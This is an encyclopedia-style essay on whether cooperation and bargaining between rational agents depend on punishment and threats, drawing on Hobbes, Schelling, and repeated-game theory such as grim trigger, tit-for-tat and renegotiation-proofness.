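# Whether cooperation and bargaining between rational agents require punishment and threats

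## The dispute and the games used to study it

In political philosophy and game theory, the problem of enforcement is the question of what stops a self-interested agent from taking the benefit of a bargain and then not doing its part. For example, a buyer pays in advance, and the seller then decides whether to ship the goods. One old answer is that only the prospect of punishment makes the seller ship, and that agents keep bargains and return favours because they would lose more than they gained by cheating. Opponents point to animals that help their relatives without any sanction, and to computer programs that can read one another's code before they act and so don't have to rely on promises. The dispute also concerns how agents reach bargains, because an agent that can punish a breach can often use the same power to extort better terms.

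### Hobbes and the Foole

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes gave the classic argument that cooperation requires the threat of punishment. He begins in chapter 14 with covenants, which are agreements under which at least one party performs later and the other has to trust it in the meantime. Hobbes argues that whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow, because "the bonds of words are too weak" to restrain ambition, avarice and anger without the fear of some coercive power. Where no such power exists, he says, the first performer merely betrays himself to his enemy, and any reasonable suspicion makes the covenant void. Hobbes considers one motive besides fear, a pride in appearing not to need to break one's word. He thinks it is real but "too rarely found to be presumed on", especially in people who pursue wealth, command or sensual pleasure, whom he takes to be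 most of mankind.

In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that people must be held to their covenants by the "terror of some punishment, greater than the benefit they expect" from breaking them. Chapter 17 contains the line that people usually quote, "Covenants, without the Sword, are but Words". There Hobbes also asks why bees and ants can live together with no coercive power over them when people cannot, and he lists six differences. The most relevant here is that among bees and ants the common good does not differ from the private good, so an insect following its own inclination also serves the rest. People agree only by covenant, which is artificial, and Hobbes is not surprised that an artificial agreement needs a common power to make it last.

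In Chapter 15, Hobbes also has a character he calls the Foole raise an objection. The Foole grants that covenants exist and that people call it injustice to break them. But he asks why a man should keep one when breaking it would benefit him, especially if he gained so much that he would no longer have to fear other men, as when someone wins a kingdom by treachery. The objection is uncomfortable for Hobbes because, as the commentary *The Fool's Heart and Hobbes' Head* observes, the Foole argues from Hobbes's own principle of self-interest, and only a very fine line separates their positions.

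Hobbes replies by narrowing the question to two situations, one where a power exists that will make the man perform and one where the other party has already performed. The answer is easy in the first. In the second, Hobbes argues from the need for allies. Nobody can defend himself alone in a condition of war, so everybody depends on confederates. A man who breaks his covenant in effect declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him. No confederacy that understood this would take him in or keep him, and outside one he perishes. He can remain in one only through other people's errors, which he cannot reasonably count on. If he gets away with it, his luck does not make the choice wise. Hobbes also answers that a rebel cannot reasonably expect to win the kingdom, and that by winning it he teaches others to take it from him in the same way.

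In this reply, the covenant-breaker suffers because others stop dealing with him, not because anyone uses force against him. They lose nothing by excluding him, since they are safer without him. Hobbes thus relies on exclusion in the state of nature, where he says covenants are only words. The two claims are compatible, because the fear of exclusion may give the second party a good reason to perform even though the first party has no assurance that the second will see it.

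The reply also depends heavily on how much the breaker stands to lose. Suppose a breach gains the breaker *g*, others discover it with probability *p*, and the breaker loses *L* if discovered. Keeping the covenant is then the better choice only if *pL* is greater than *g*. Hobbes reaches his conclusion by making *L* as large as death. But for a trader who can move to the next town and start again, *p* and *L* may both be small, and the Foole seems to have the stronger argument.

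### Whether a commitment needs a penalty

Two commenters on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, briefly had much the same disagreement while arguing about whether an agent that always maximises its expected utility can make a credible promise. One held that a commitment mechanism, in the usual sense, must penalise a party that breaks its word. Without that penalty, the promise is what game theorists call cheap talk, which has no direct effect on payoffs and binds nobody. The other had in mind an agent that demonstrates to its counterpart that it is cooperative, for example by showing its source code, and wrote that this idea "has nothing to do with crime and punishment".

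Part of the dispute is over what "commitment" means. The economics teaching site EconPort defines a commitment device as a way of changing incentives so that otherwise empty threats or promises become credible. Its example is omertà, the mafia's vow of silence. The mafia kills members who give evidence, and if the threat works, silence becomes a prisoner's best choice whatever his partner does. This is close to Hobbes's argument, with the mafia in place of the sovereign. The glossary entry *commitment mechanisms* on the forum LessWrong is broader, covering any tool or technique for committing in advance. It describes many of them as working through penalties for failure, so a penalty is optional under that definition.

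The defender of source code offered "always cooperate" as an example of a committed strategy. The critic objected that this strategy is unstable and fails to maximise expected utility in the vast majority of environments. The defender called the objection tangential and suggested tit-for-tat instead, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Tit-for-tat is more stable because it answers defection with defection, withdrawing cooperation from players who do not return it. A program that reads its opponent's code may do something similar if it checks whether the other program looks cooperative and acts on the result, as Caspar Oesterheld describes in AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026). Much of the remaining dispute therefore depends on whether withholding cooperation counts as punishment.

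### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory makes such questions easier to analyse by specifying exactly what each party can do to the other. A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. Payoffs are utilities, numbers that represent how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another, taking into account everything the agent cares about. When outcomes depend on chance, the agent maximises expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities.

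"Self-interested" here means only that an agent pursues its own goals, which may be generous or strange. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* pits humans against a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. The machine cares as little about human deaths as humans care about paperclips, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff.

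| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better in both cases, so game theorists say it strictly dominates cooperating. Player 2 faces the same comparison. The philosopher Brian Skyrms (2007) illustrates the point with two tired men in a boat, each with his own pair of oars. Both would like to reach the opposite shore, but they could camp where they are, and each prefers not to row whatever the other does.

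A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switches alone falls from 1 to 0. No other outcome is an equilibrium. If both players cooperate, either can go from 3 to 5 by defecting, and if only one cooperates, that player can go from 0 to 1 by defecting. Yet both players prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them 3 each, to mutual defection, which gives them 1 each. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off, but two agents who each choose correctly by their own standards forgo it.

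This verdict holds only if the numbers represent the players' actual payoffs, as Critch (2016) notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Defecting must not, for instance, harm a player's reputation in a way that the table leaves out. Hobbes's remedy changes the payoffs. If a sovereign fines every defector *F* units of utility, defecting yields 5 − *F* against a cooperator and 1 − *F* against a defector. Cooperating is better in both cases once *F* exceeds 2, which is the benefit a player could expect from breaking an agreement to cooperate. If the sovereign catches only a share *p* of defectors, *pF* has to exceed 2. With a fine between 1 and 2, each player prefers to cooperate if the other defects and to defect if the other cooperates, so mutual cooperation is still not an equilibrium.

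But if the fine is large enough, the players are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. The LessWrong critic made the same point, noting that the one-shot game by definition has no commitment mechanism. Getting cooperation requires changing the payoffs, the number of rounds, what the players know about each other, or the theory of rational choice under which they should defect.

Many joint tasks offer no temptation to shirk. In another of Skyrms's boats, the men again have two sets of oars, but a hot dinner waits on the opposite shore. He calls this Prisoner's Delight, and cooperation is easy. Hobbes's bees are in much the same position. In a third boat, the men sit side by side with one oar each, and a man who rows alone goes in circles. This is a stag hunt, a game in which each player wants to do his part if the other does. It has two equilibria, since either both men row or neither does. A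 rower gains nothing by stopping while the other rows, so he needs confidence that his partner will row.

Skyrms considers large populations whose members meet at random in pairs and shift toward strategies that succeed. Cooperation takes over in Prisoner's Delight, defection takes over in the prisoner's dilemma, and either may take over in the stag hunt, depending on how many members cooperate at the start. The claim that cooperation requires punishment is therefore plausible at most for games in which someone gains by defecting on a cooperator.

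### How far one player can push another down

How severe a punishment can be depends on the game. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as possible. In the table above, player 1's best response is always to defect, which earns it 5 if player 2 cooperates and 1 if player 2 defects. Player 2 can therefore hold player 1 to 1 by defecting. Randomising can't push the payoff any lower, because if player 2 cooperates with probability *q*, player 1 can defect and expect 5*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 4*q*, which is smallest when *q* is zero. Player 1's minimax payoff is therefore 1, and by symmetry so is player 2's.

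No one can force the table's payoff of 0 on a player. A player gets 0 only by cooperating with a defector, and could have gotten 1 by defecting instead.

The minimax payoff here equals the payoff from mutual defection, so the worst thing one player can do to another in a prisoner's dilemma is to stop cooperating. The game works well for studying withheld cooperation, but it can't be used to study anything harsher. That changes if each player has a third action, such as burning down the other's barn, that leaves the victim with −2 whatever the victim does. The minimax payoff then drops from 1 to −2. If burning the barn also lowers the payoff of the player who does it, players can punish each other at a loss to themselves, and they can make a much more frightening threat than defection.

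### Keeping an agreement and settling its terms

The prisoner's dilemma is also misleading because it makes the content of the agreement look obvious. Mintoff, in a thesis on rational cooperation, remarks that the two players could rationally agree on only one outcome, mutual cooperation, whereas cooperating typically involves at least two separate problems. One of these is usually how to divide the gains. Cant and Johnstone (2009) note in *How Threats Influence the Evolutionary Resolution of Within-Group Conflict* that in most cases of cooperation in nature, individuals can produce a surplus together but are in conflict over how to share it.

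Game theorists describe this as a bargaining problem, which consists of a feasible set and a disagreement point. The feasible set contains every pair of payoffs that the two parties could bring about by agreement, and the disagreement point is the pair they receive if they don't agree. Even the prisoner's dilemma becomes a bargaining problem once the players can agree on a lottery over its four outcomes. If the disagreement point is mutual defection, which gives each player 1, they could agree to cooperate and get 3 each. Player 1 could instead propose a lottery with a two-thirds chance that it defects while player 2 cooperates, and a one-third chance of mutual cooperation. Player 1 would then expect about 4.33 and player 2 exactly 1, the same as with no deal. Player 2 could propose the reverse. There is a range of efficient agreements between these extremes, and moving from one to another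 always benefits one player at the other's expense.

In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, the pseudonymous forum writer Diffractor describes one way to set the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if talks fail. Each side picks a fallback strategy, and the two strategies played against each other determine the disagreement point. Each side therefore has some control over it, and a bargainer might choose a fallback because it hurts the other side. John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem takes the disagreement point as an input, so a more harmful fallback can get the bargainer better terms.

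Enforcing an agreement and deciding its terms are separate tasks, and a threat may do one without doing the other. In *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, Hobbes holds that a prisoner of war who promises a ransom in exchange for his life owes the money, even though he promised out of fear. The captor's threat to kill him settled the terms, but it no longer enforces them once the captor has let him go on trust. If the prisoner pays, he must have another reason. Conversely, two merchants may agree on a price with no threat beyond taking their business elsewhere, and still want a court to enforce the contract.

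One can therefore accept Hobbes's view of enforcement and still deny that rational agents need threats to reach a bargain. The reverse is also possible, since agents that could read each other's source code might keep every agreement without fear of punishment, yet still threaten each other over which agreement to make.

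## What counts as a threat or a punishment

Whether bargaining requires threats depends on what counts as a threat, and whether cooperation requires punishment depends just as much on what counts as punishment. People use the word "threat" for a robber's demand, a union's strike notice and a shopkeeper's refusal to lower a price. Hardly anyone could bargain without threats if all of these count, but most people do so every day if only the robber's demand counts.

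### Schelling's definitions

Most later writers start from the work of the economist Thomas Schelling. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) points out that someone who threatens to fight if attacked is only describing incentives he already has. A different kind of threat is to do something the threatener has no incentive to do, either before or after the event, such as bumping a car that does not yield or calling a costly strike over a few cents an hour. He makes the threat because, if it works, he gets what he wants without having to carry it out.

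Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published 1960) reserves the word "threat" for cases like the strike and the bumped car. The threatener says that if the other party acts in a certain way, he will do something he would then "manifestly prefer not to do". If he would want to do it anyway, Schelling suggests calling it a "warning". For example, telling a trespasser that you will call the police is a warning, while telling him that you will shoot is a threat.

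Promises are harder to define. Schelling describes a promise as a commitment to the other party in the bargain, which people need whenever an agreement leaves someone an incentive to cheat. Defining a promise as a commitment the other party welcomes doesn't quite work, as Schelling shows with the following game. Column chooses first and Row responds, and the first number in each cell is Row's payoff.

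| | Column chooses I | Column chooses II |
|---|---|---|
| **Row chooses i** | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| **Row chooses ii** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |

Without threats or promises, Row would answer I with i and II with ii. Column therefore chooses I and gets 5, while Row gets only 2. Suppose Row threatens to answer I with ii. Column would then get only 1 by choosing I, but would still prefer that to the 0 it expects from II. Row must also promise to answer II with i. Column then chooses II, and both players get 4. The promise benefits Column once it has chosen II, but Column would have been better off if Row had been unable to make one, because the threat would have failed. Schelling gives the real-life example of spies, who won't give themselves up under the threat of relentless pursuit alone because they also need a promise of immunity. He concludes that "threat" and "promise" are probably best treated as names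 for different aspects of one tactic, selective and conditional self-commitment.

An agent punishes another when it lowers the other's payoff in response to something the other did. A threat that works doesn't have to be carried out, so no punishment follows. An agent can also punish without having made a threat, as when someone takes revenge without warning.

### Worse off than what?

A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they don't comply, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they do. Telling the two apart requires a baseline, the situation against which "worse off" and "better off" are measured. In the encyclopedia article *Coercion*, Kiener traces the modern discussion of this baseline to a 1969 article by the philosopher Robert Nozick.

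One candidate is the status quo, or the normally expected course of events. It correctly classifies the robber's demand as a threat, since people normally keep both their money and their lives. But it does badly when expectations shift. The lecture handout *Coercion* (2026) reports the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises his prices leaves customers worse off than before, although he is only making a poorer offer.

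Another candidate is what the agent would have done if it had no way of influencing the other party. Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, builds a theory of contract law on this comparison, and calls a threat "contrived" if the person making it would not have taken the threatened action had they been unable to threaten it. Suppose a builder announces halfway through a job that he will stop unless the owner pays him more. If his costs have risen so much that he would have stopped anyway, he is giving a warning. The warning benefits the owner, who may prefer paying more to being left with half a house. If the builder would otherwise have finished the job, the threat is contrived, and the owner would be better off if the builder had been unable to make it. The status quo doesn't separate these two cases, since the owner expected a finished house in both.

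A commenter on the LessWrong post *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* proposed nearly the same test while discussing a firefighters' union. The test asks what strategy the other player would choose if they did not think you could respond to incentives.

Elhauge and Schelling disagree about whether a threat becomes a warning when the threatener deliberately commits himself to carrying it out. Suppose someone arranges to suffer a heavy penalty if he backs down, and then tells his victim. Schelling holds that the arrangement changes the threatener's real incentives, so the announcement is "in effect" a warning. Elhauge still classes it as a contrived threat, because the threatener would never have made the arrangement without the power to threaten. Elhauge's comparison starts before the arrangement, and it seems better for deciding whether an outcome depended on threats.

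The remaining candidate for the baseline is what the other party has a right to. In Nozick's best-known example, which Kiener quotes, a slave owner beats his slave every morning whatever the slave does. One day the owner proposes to skip the next day's beating if and only if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with the normal course of events, and also compared with what the owner would do if he had no influence over the slave, since he would beat the slave regardless. It is a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick classes it as a threat because the slave prefers the morally required course of events to the usual one.

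Many people will share Nozick's judgement, and it counts against the other two baselines. Elhauge's reply to the general argument is that if the law bans people from announcing wrongs they would commit anyway, the wrongs will still occur and the victims will lose the chance to avoid them. This is a good reason to let the slave accept the deal, but it doesn't make "offer" sound like the right word for it.

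According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Alan Wertheimer thinks that several baselines are useful and that the choice depends on what is at issue. Hobbes and his opponents disagree about whether agents would still cooperate if they could not influence one another by the prospect of harm. That is a causal question, so the most suitable baseline is what the agent would otherwise have done. A moral baseline would let either side win by definition. For instance, if people who break covenants deserve their penalties, the sovereign's "terror" takes nothing from them that they had a right to, so it would no longer count as a threat. The counterfactual baseline can be hard to apply in practice because observers often can't tell what someone would otherwise have done.

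### Milder and harsher punishments

The mildest punishment is withheld cooperation, in which an agent stops giving a benefit and goes back to acting as it would without an agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, this reduces the other player's payoff from 3 to 1. In costly punishment, an agent accepts a loss to push another's payoff below what it would have been without cooperation. Burning down a neighbour's barn at a loss to oneself is an example.

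A threat is coercive if an agent uses it to extract a concession rather than to enforce an existing agreement. "Coercive" here refers only to the threat's purpose, not to its harshness or the fairness of the demand. Threatening to withhold cooperation is therefore coercive when the aim is to extract a concession, while threatening to burn a barn to enforce a fair contract is not.

Tit-for-tat's defection is a punishment, since it lowers the other player's payoff because that player defected. Whether it is also a threat depends on the baseline. A self-interested player whose moves had no influence on the other would defect in every round, because defecting strictly dominates. By that baseline, tit-for-tat never threatens anything worse than its user would have done anyway. It offers cooperation as a conditional benefit, which is closer to a promise. The defection looks like a threat only if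 it is compared with an established run of mutual cooperation. Much of the disagreement over whether reciprocity "rests on threats" may come from people using these different baselines.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, say $10, and the other accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, neither gets anything. Rejecting an offer of $1 is withheld cooperation, because it leaves the proposer with what he would have had without a deal. But the responder gives up $1 by rejecting, whereas a player who defects against a defector in the prisoner's dilemma gives up nothing in that round. A responder with no influence over the proposal would take the dollar, so a policy of rejecting anything under $4 is a threat. It is a coercive threat, even if $4 is a modest demand, because there is no earlier agreement to enforce.

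Workers who announce a strike are giving a warning if they would leave at the present wage anyway. More often, they would rather work at that wage than go through a long stoppage, so the announcement is a threat. If they only stop working, they are withholding cooperation. If they also pay to keep out replacements whom the employer could have hired if the union had never existed, they may leave the employer worse off than it would be without cooperation, which is costly punishment. Their threat is coercive if they want a raise, but not if they want wages the employer has already agreed to pay.

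Whether walking away from a sale is a threat depends on the price. Schelling imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000. If the seller asks $22,000, the buyer would refuse even if refusing influenced no one, so saying he will walk away is a warning. If the seller asks $18,000 and the buyer refuses to pay more than $16,000, he is threatening to give up a purchase he would rather make. Both refusals leave the seller with an unsold house, but only the second is a threat by the counterfactual baseline.

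Finally, suppose a builder signs a contract that fines him $100 for every day he is late. The owner would have no reason to ask for this clause if he could not influence the builder, so it is a threat. It isn't coercive, though, because it enforces terms the builder has accepted. The fine is harsher than withheld cooperation in that it can leave the builder worse off than if he had never signed. But imposing it costs the owner nothing if he can deduct the money from the final payment.

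The builder may even want the clause, because being open to punishment lets an agent make promises that others will believe. Schelling notes that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations. It is a privilege because nobody would lend to a company that could not be sued.

### Why some threats are not credible

A credible threat is one that the threatener would have reason to carry out if the other side defied it. Game theorists test for this by backward induction, working out the last decision in a game first and then reasoning back to the beginning.

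In a game with payoffs adapted from one of Schelling's examples, the target of a threat first decides whether to concede. If it refuses, the threatener either backs down or carries out the threat.

| What happens | Threatener's payoff | Target's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Target concedes | 2 | 1 |
| Target refuses, threatener backs down | 1 | 2 |
| Target refuses, threatener carries out the threat | 0 | 0 |

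If the target refuses, the threatener gets 1 by backing down and 0 by carrying out the threat, so it backs down. The target can predict this, so it expects 2 from refusing and 1 from conceding, and it refuses.

But the game also has a Nash equilibrium in which the threat works. Suppose the threatener's strategy is to carry out the threat after any refusal, and the target's strategy is to concede. The target can't gain by switching, because refusing would give it 0. The threatener can't gain either, because it already gets 2 and never has to carry out the threat. Yet if the target did refuse, the threatener would not want to follow its own strategy.

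To exclude such cases, game theorists use a stricter concept, subgame perfect equilibrium. A subgame is the part of a game that remains after some point. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, the strategies form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that never arise in play. A strategy of carrying out the threat fails this test because the threatener does better by backing down after a refusal. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium of this game, the target refuses and the threatener backs down.

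Schelling argues that a threatener with many targets can point to a long-run benefit from punishing the first few, because doing so helps make its later threats credible. The economist Reinhard Selten showed in 1978 that backward induction undermines this argument when everyone knows how many encounters there will be. *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information* (Rasmusen, 2005) presents Selten's result with a chain store that has outlets in 20 markets and faces a possible competitor in each. If a competitor enters, the store can fight it or share the market, and fighting costs the store more than sharing.

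In the 20th market, the store has no later competitors to deter, so the competitor enters and the store shares the market. Everybody knows this will happen, so fighting in the 19th market would not deter the last competitor, and the store shares there too. The same reasoning applies to the 18th market and so on back to the first, so every competitor enters and the store never fights. Game theorists call this the chain-store paradox because people expect a real chain to fight early and gain a reputation for it. "Always fight" paired with "never enter" is a Nash equilibrium here too, but it isn't subgame perfect.

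The argument requires a known last market and competitors who are certain of the store's payoffs. Rasmusen considers incomplete information the most successful way to reconcile the theory with what people think real firms do.

Mild punishments can also lack credibility. Rasmusen notes that tit-for-tat is almost never subgame perfect in the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma without discounting. If one tit-for-tat player defects once and then returns to the strategy, the two players take turns defecting. With the payoffs used here, each then averages 2.5 a round, but the victim could have averaged 3 by ignoring the first defection.

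### How commitment restores a threat

A threatener can make a threat credible by changing its own later incentives or options. Suppose that in the threat game above, the threatener arranges beforehand to lose *c* utility if it backs down. After a refusal, it now gets 1 − *c* by backing down and 0 by carrying out the threat. If *c* is greater than 1, it carries out the threat. The target knows this, so it expects 0 from refusing and 1 from conceding, and it concedes. The threatener gets 2 and never incurs the penalty. The target has to learn of the arrangement before it chooses. If it has already committed to refusing, both players get 0.

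Schelling's house buyer can use the same method. The house is worth $20,000 to him, and he makes an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for it. Buying at $17,000 would have left him $3,000 ahead, but with the bet it leaves him $2,000 behind. The seller can now only take $16,000 or keep the house. Schelling adds that the seller might pay the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, so the commitment holds only if the third party won't release the buyer from it.

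The size of the threatener's own loss doesn't matter once the commitment is firm and the target knows it. In Schelling's example, someone threatens to blow his brains out over your new suit unless you give him the last slice of toast. Your decision depends on whether he has arranged to have to do it, just as it would if he had threatened to throw his scrambled eggs. Schelling rejects the view that a threat is plausible only if it would hurt the target more than the threatener. But he accepts that relative losses matter when a mistake is possible, because the threatener may then have to act.

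Elhauge points out that making a threat can give the threatener a reason to carry it out, through anger or concern for reputation. A contrived threat can therefore be credible, even though the threatener would not have performed the act if threats had been impossible.

Commitment and punishment are separate. The house buyer's bet commits him by punishing him, but an agent can also commit by removing an option. Schelling suggests that two countries that want to agree not to make military use of an island may have to destroy its usefulness. Neither would then need to punish the other for using it. He contrasts this with the case of a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner, but only if the prisoner can bind himself not to inform. If the prisoner has done something he could be blackmailed for, he can make his promise believable by confessing it to the kidnapper, who then has a way to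 punish him.

Punishment also occurs without commitment. An owner who deducts a late fee gains money by doing so, so he doesn't need to bind himself to it in advance. Even if cooperation needs commitment, then, it doesn't follow that it needs punishment, contrary to what the LessWrong critic assumed.

### Three versions of the claim

The claim that cooperation requires punishment and threats could mean any of the following, in games where someone gains by defecting on a cooperator:

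1. **Conditional response.** Agents cooperate only if at least some of them treat others differently depending on what those others do or are disposed to do.
2. **Costly punishment.** Agents cooperate only if someone is prepared to pay to push defectors below the payoff they would have with no cooperation.
3. **Coercive threats.** Agents cooperate only if some of them use threats to extract concessions.

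The conditional-response claim is the logically weakest, because costly punishment and coercive threats are both conditional responses. Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, study games in which each player submits a rule that makes its action depend on the other's, such as "I go on vacation if you go." In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can submit the rule of cooperating if and only if the other cooperates. A player who switches to unconditional defection lowers its payoff from 3 to 1, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, and the only sanction is withheld cooperation. Something must put the rules into effect, such as a computer or a trusted third party. To refute the conditional-response claim, one would have to find agents who keep cooperating despite a temptation to defect, and who would do so however the others behaved.

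The costly-punishment claim is closer to Hobbes's argument for the sovereign. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar traditional justification of state coercion, in which the state makes cooperation possible among people "not linked by ties of affection or blood" by punishing those who fail to keep agreements. If cooperation lasted among agents who merely stopped dealing with cheats, that would count against the costly-punishment claim but be consistent with the conditional-response claim.

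The coercive-threat claim is mainly about how agents settle the terms of a bargain. Settling terms is a separate task from enforcing them, so this claim could be true or false independently of the costly-punishment claim.

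## Why reciprocity in repeated games rests on conditional responses

Agents who meet repeatedly can cooperate without a sovereign, because each can make its later behaviour depend on what the other has done. This is the usual reply to Hobbes. But repetition alone is not enough, because in the repeated prisoner's dilemma a self-interested player cooperates in equilibrium only if the other player would respond to a defection.

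### The argument for necessity

The argument has three premises:

1. The players choose simultaneously in each round, and defecting earns a player more in that round whatever the other does.
2. Each player wants only to maximise its own payoffs over the whole game, though it may give later rounds less weight.
3. The other player's later moves do not depend on what this player does now.

If all three premises hold, the player should defect. Suppose that in some equilibrium player 1 cooperates in one round even though player 2's later moves don't depend on that move. Player 1 could instead defect in that round and afterwards make the same moves it would have made anyway. With the payoffs from the first section, player 1 would gain 2 in that round if player 2 cooperates (5 instead of 3) and 1 if player 2 defects (1 instead of 0), and the later rounds would not change. Since player 1 gains by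 changing only its own strategy, the original strategies were not an equilibrium. Premises 1 and 2 just describe the game and its players, so any equilibrium with cooperation must violate premise 3.

Modica (2025), in *Notes for Repeated Games*, applies the same reasoning to repeated games in general. If opponents' future play does not depend on what a player does today, she should choose whatever is best in today's round alone. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, consider the view that past moves are sunk and so should not affect anyone's behaviour. They note that this view would rule out all threats, and therefore any cooperation that depends on repetition.

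The response also has to be large enough. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value now of a payoff of 1 in the next round. It lies between 0 and 1 and is lower if the players are impatient or the game might end. Suppose player 1 expects to average *V* per round from the next round on if it cooperates now, and *W* if it defects now. By defecting on a cooperator, player 1 gains 2 immediately but loses an average of *V* − *W* per round afterward, a loss worth δ(*V* − *W*)/(1 − δ) now. Player 1 therefore cooperates only if this loss is at least 2. With a δ of 0.9, it must expect defection to lower its average later payoff by at least 0.22 per round.

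The response is a punishment, though it may consist only of withholding cooperation. The proof does not show that anyone has to harm the defector or take a loss to punish it. It also does not cover programs that read each other's code before moving, because one program's current move can then depend on the other's current move.

### Grim trigger and tit-for-tat

The simplest strategy that supports cooperation is grim trigger, in which a player cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. If both players use it, each gets 3 per round. A player who defects gets 5 once and 1 in every round after that, for a weighted average of 5(1 − δ) + δ. Cooperating is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 1/2. If the players don't discount future payoffs but the game may end after any round, an even chance of another round is enough.

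No strategy can sustain permanent mutual cooperation at a lower δ than grim trigger can. Player 2 can't hold player 1 below its minimax payoff of 1, so player 1 can lose at most 2 per round by defecting, and grim trigger imposes that full loss. Once both players are defecting forever, neither can gain by cooperating, so the threat is credible and grim trigger is subgame perfect.

Tit-for-tat punishes more mildly than grim trigger. A player who defects once against it and then cooperates gets 5 and 0 instead of 3 and 3, gaining 2 now and losing 3 in the next round. This deters defection only if 3δ is at least 2, so δ must be at least 2/3. The threshold is the same for a player who defects every second round. Cooperation under tit-for-tat therefore requires more patient players than cooperation under grim trigger.

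Tit-for-tat's punishments also lack credibility, even with discounting. Punishing a single defection starts the alternating defections from the previous section, which give the punisher an average of 5/(1 + δ) per round. Ignoring the defection would give it 3 per round, which is better when δ exceeds 2/3. After both players have defected, tit-for-tat has them defect forever, but a player does better by cooperating once if δ exceeds 1/4. So no value of δ makes tit-for-tat subgame perfect in this game. In a game with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, Modica finds that it is subgame perfect only when δ is exactly 1/2.

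### A known last round

All of this requires that the players never know they are in the last round. If they do, they defect in it, and the same backward induction as in the chain store's game leads them to defect in every earlier round too. Rasmusen (2006) shows in *Reputation and Repeated Games* that the result is even stronger for a prisoner's dilemma of known length. Unlike in the chain store's game, even threats that aren't credible can't change the outcome, and both players defect throughout in every Nash equilibrium. In the last round with any cooperation, a cooperating player could safely defect, because both players will defect from then on anyway and the other player has no worse response.

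Uncertainty about when a game will end helps sustain cooperation only if another round always remains possible. Rasmusen contrasts a game that will end at some unknown time before a fixed date with one that has a constant chance of ending after each round. The first behaves like a game of known length, because the maximum time remaining shrinks to zero. In the second, the chance of further rounds stays the same however long the players have been playing.

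Players can also cooperate in a game with a fixed end if they are slightly unsure about each other. In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) suppose each player has a small chance of being "crazy", meaning it follows grim trigger regardless of its interests. An ordinary player then risks a little by cooperating, but could gain many rounds of cooperation if the other player is crazy. Suppose the chance is 10 percent. With *n* rounds left and no discounting, defecting gets at most 5 + (*n* − 1). Cooperating gets 3*n* against a crazy player and at least *n* − 1 against an ordinary one. By this bound, an ordinary player cooperates as long as at least 25 rounds remain, or at least 250 if the chance is 1 percent.

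This explanation still depends on a conditional response, because the crazy player stops cooperating after a defection. A player known to cooperate unconditionally would give other players no reason to cooperate.

### Forgiving a breach

Grim trigger has another weakness if the players can talk. After a defection, it leaves both with 1 per round when they could be getting 3. The victim might propose that they start again, and both would gain by agreeing. But if players expect this, they have no reason to fear the punishment. Farrell and Maskin argue that it is inconsistent to believe both that players can sustain cooperation and that they would give it up forever after one defection.

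Farrell and Maskin (1989) propose that a credible equilibrium should at least be weakly renegotiation-proof. An equilibrium fails this test if the way play would continue after one history is strictly better for both players than the way it would continue after another, because players who reached the worse continuation would agree to switch. Grim trigger fails because permanent cooperation is better for both players than permanent defection.

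Mutual cooperation can still pass the test if the punishment benefits the victim. Suppose that after a defection, the offender must cooperate for one round while the victim defects, and then both return to cooperating. If the offender refuses, the penance starts again. An offender gets 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3, so the punishment deters defection when δ is at least 2/3, the same threshold as for tit-for-tat. The offender accepts the penance if δ is at least 1/3, since refusing gets it 1 now but delays the return to 3 by a round. The victim gets 5 during the penance, so it has no reason to skip it. No other plan would make both players better off at that point, so they have nothing to renegotiate.

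The usual two-player punishments are odd in comparison. The victim may be willing to punish only because the offender would otherwise punish the victim for being lenient, as a review of *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989) points out.

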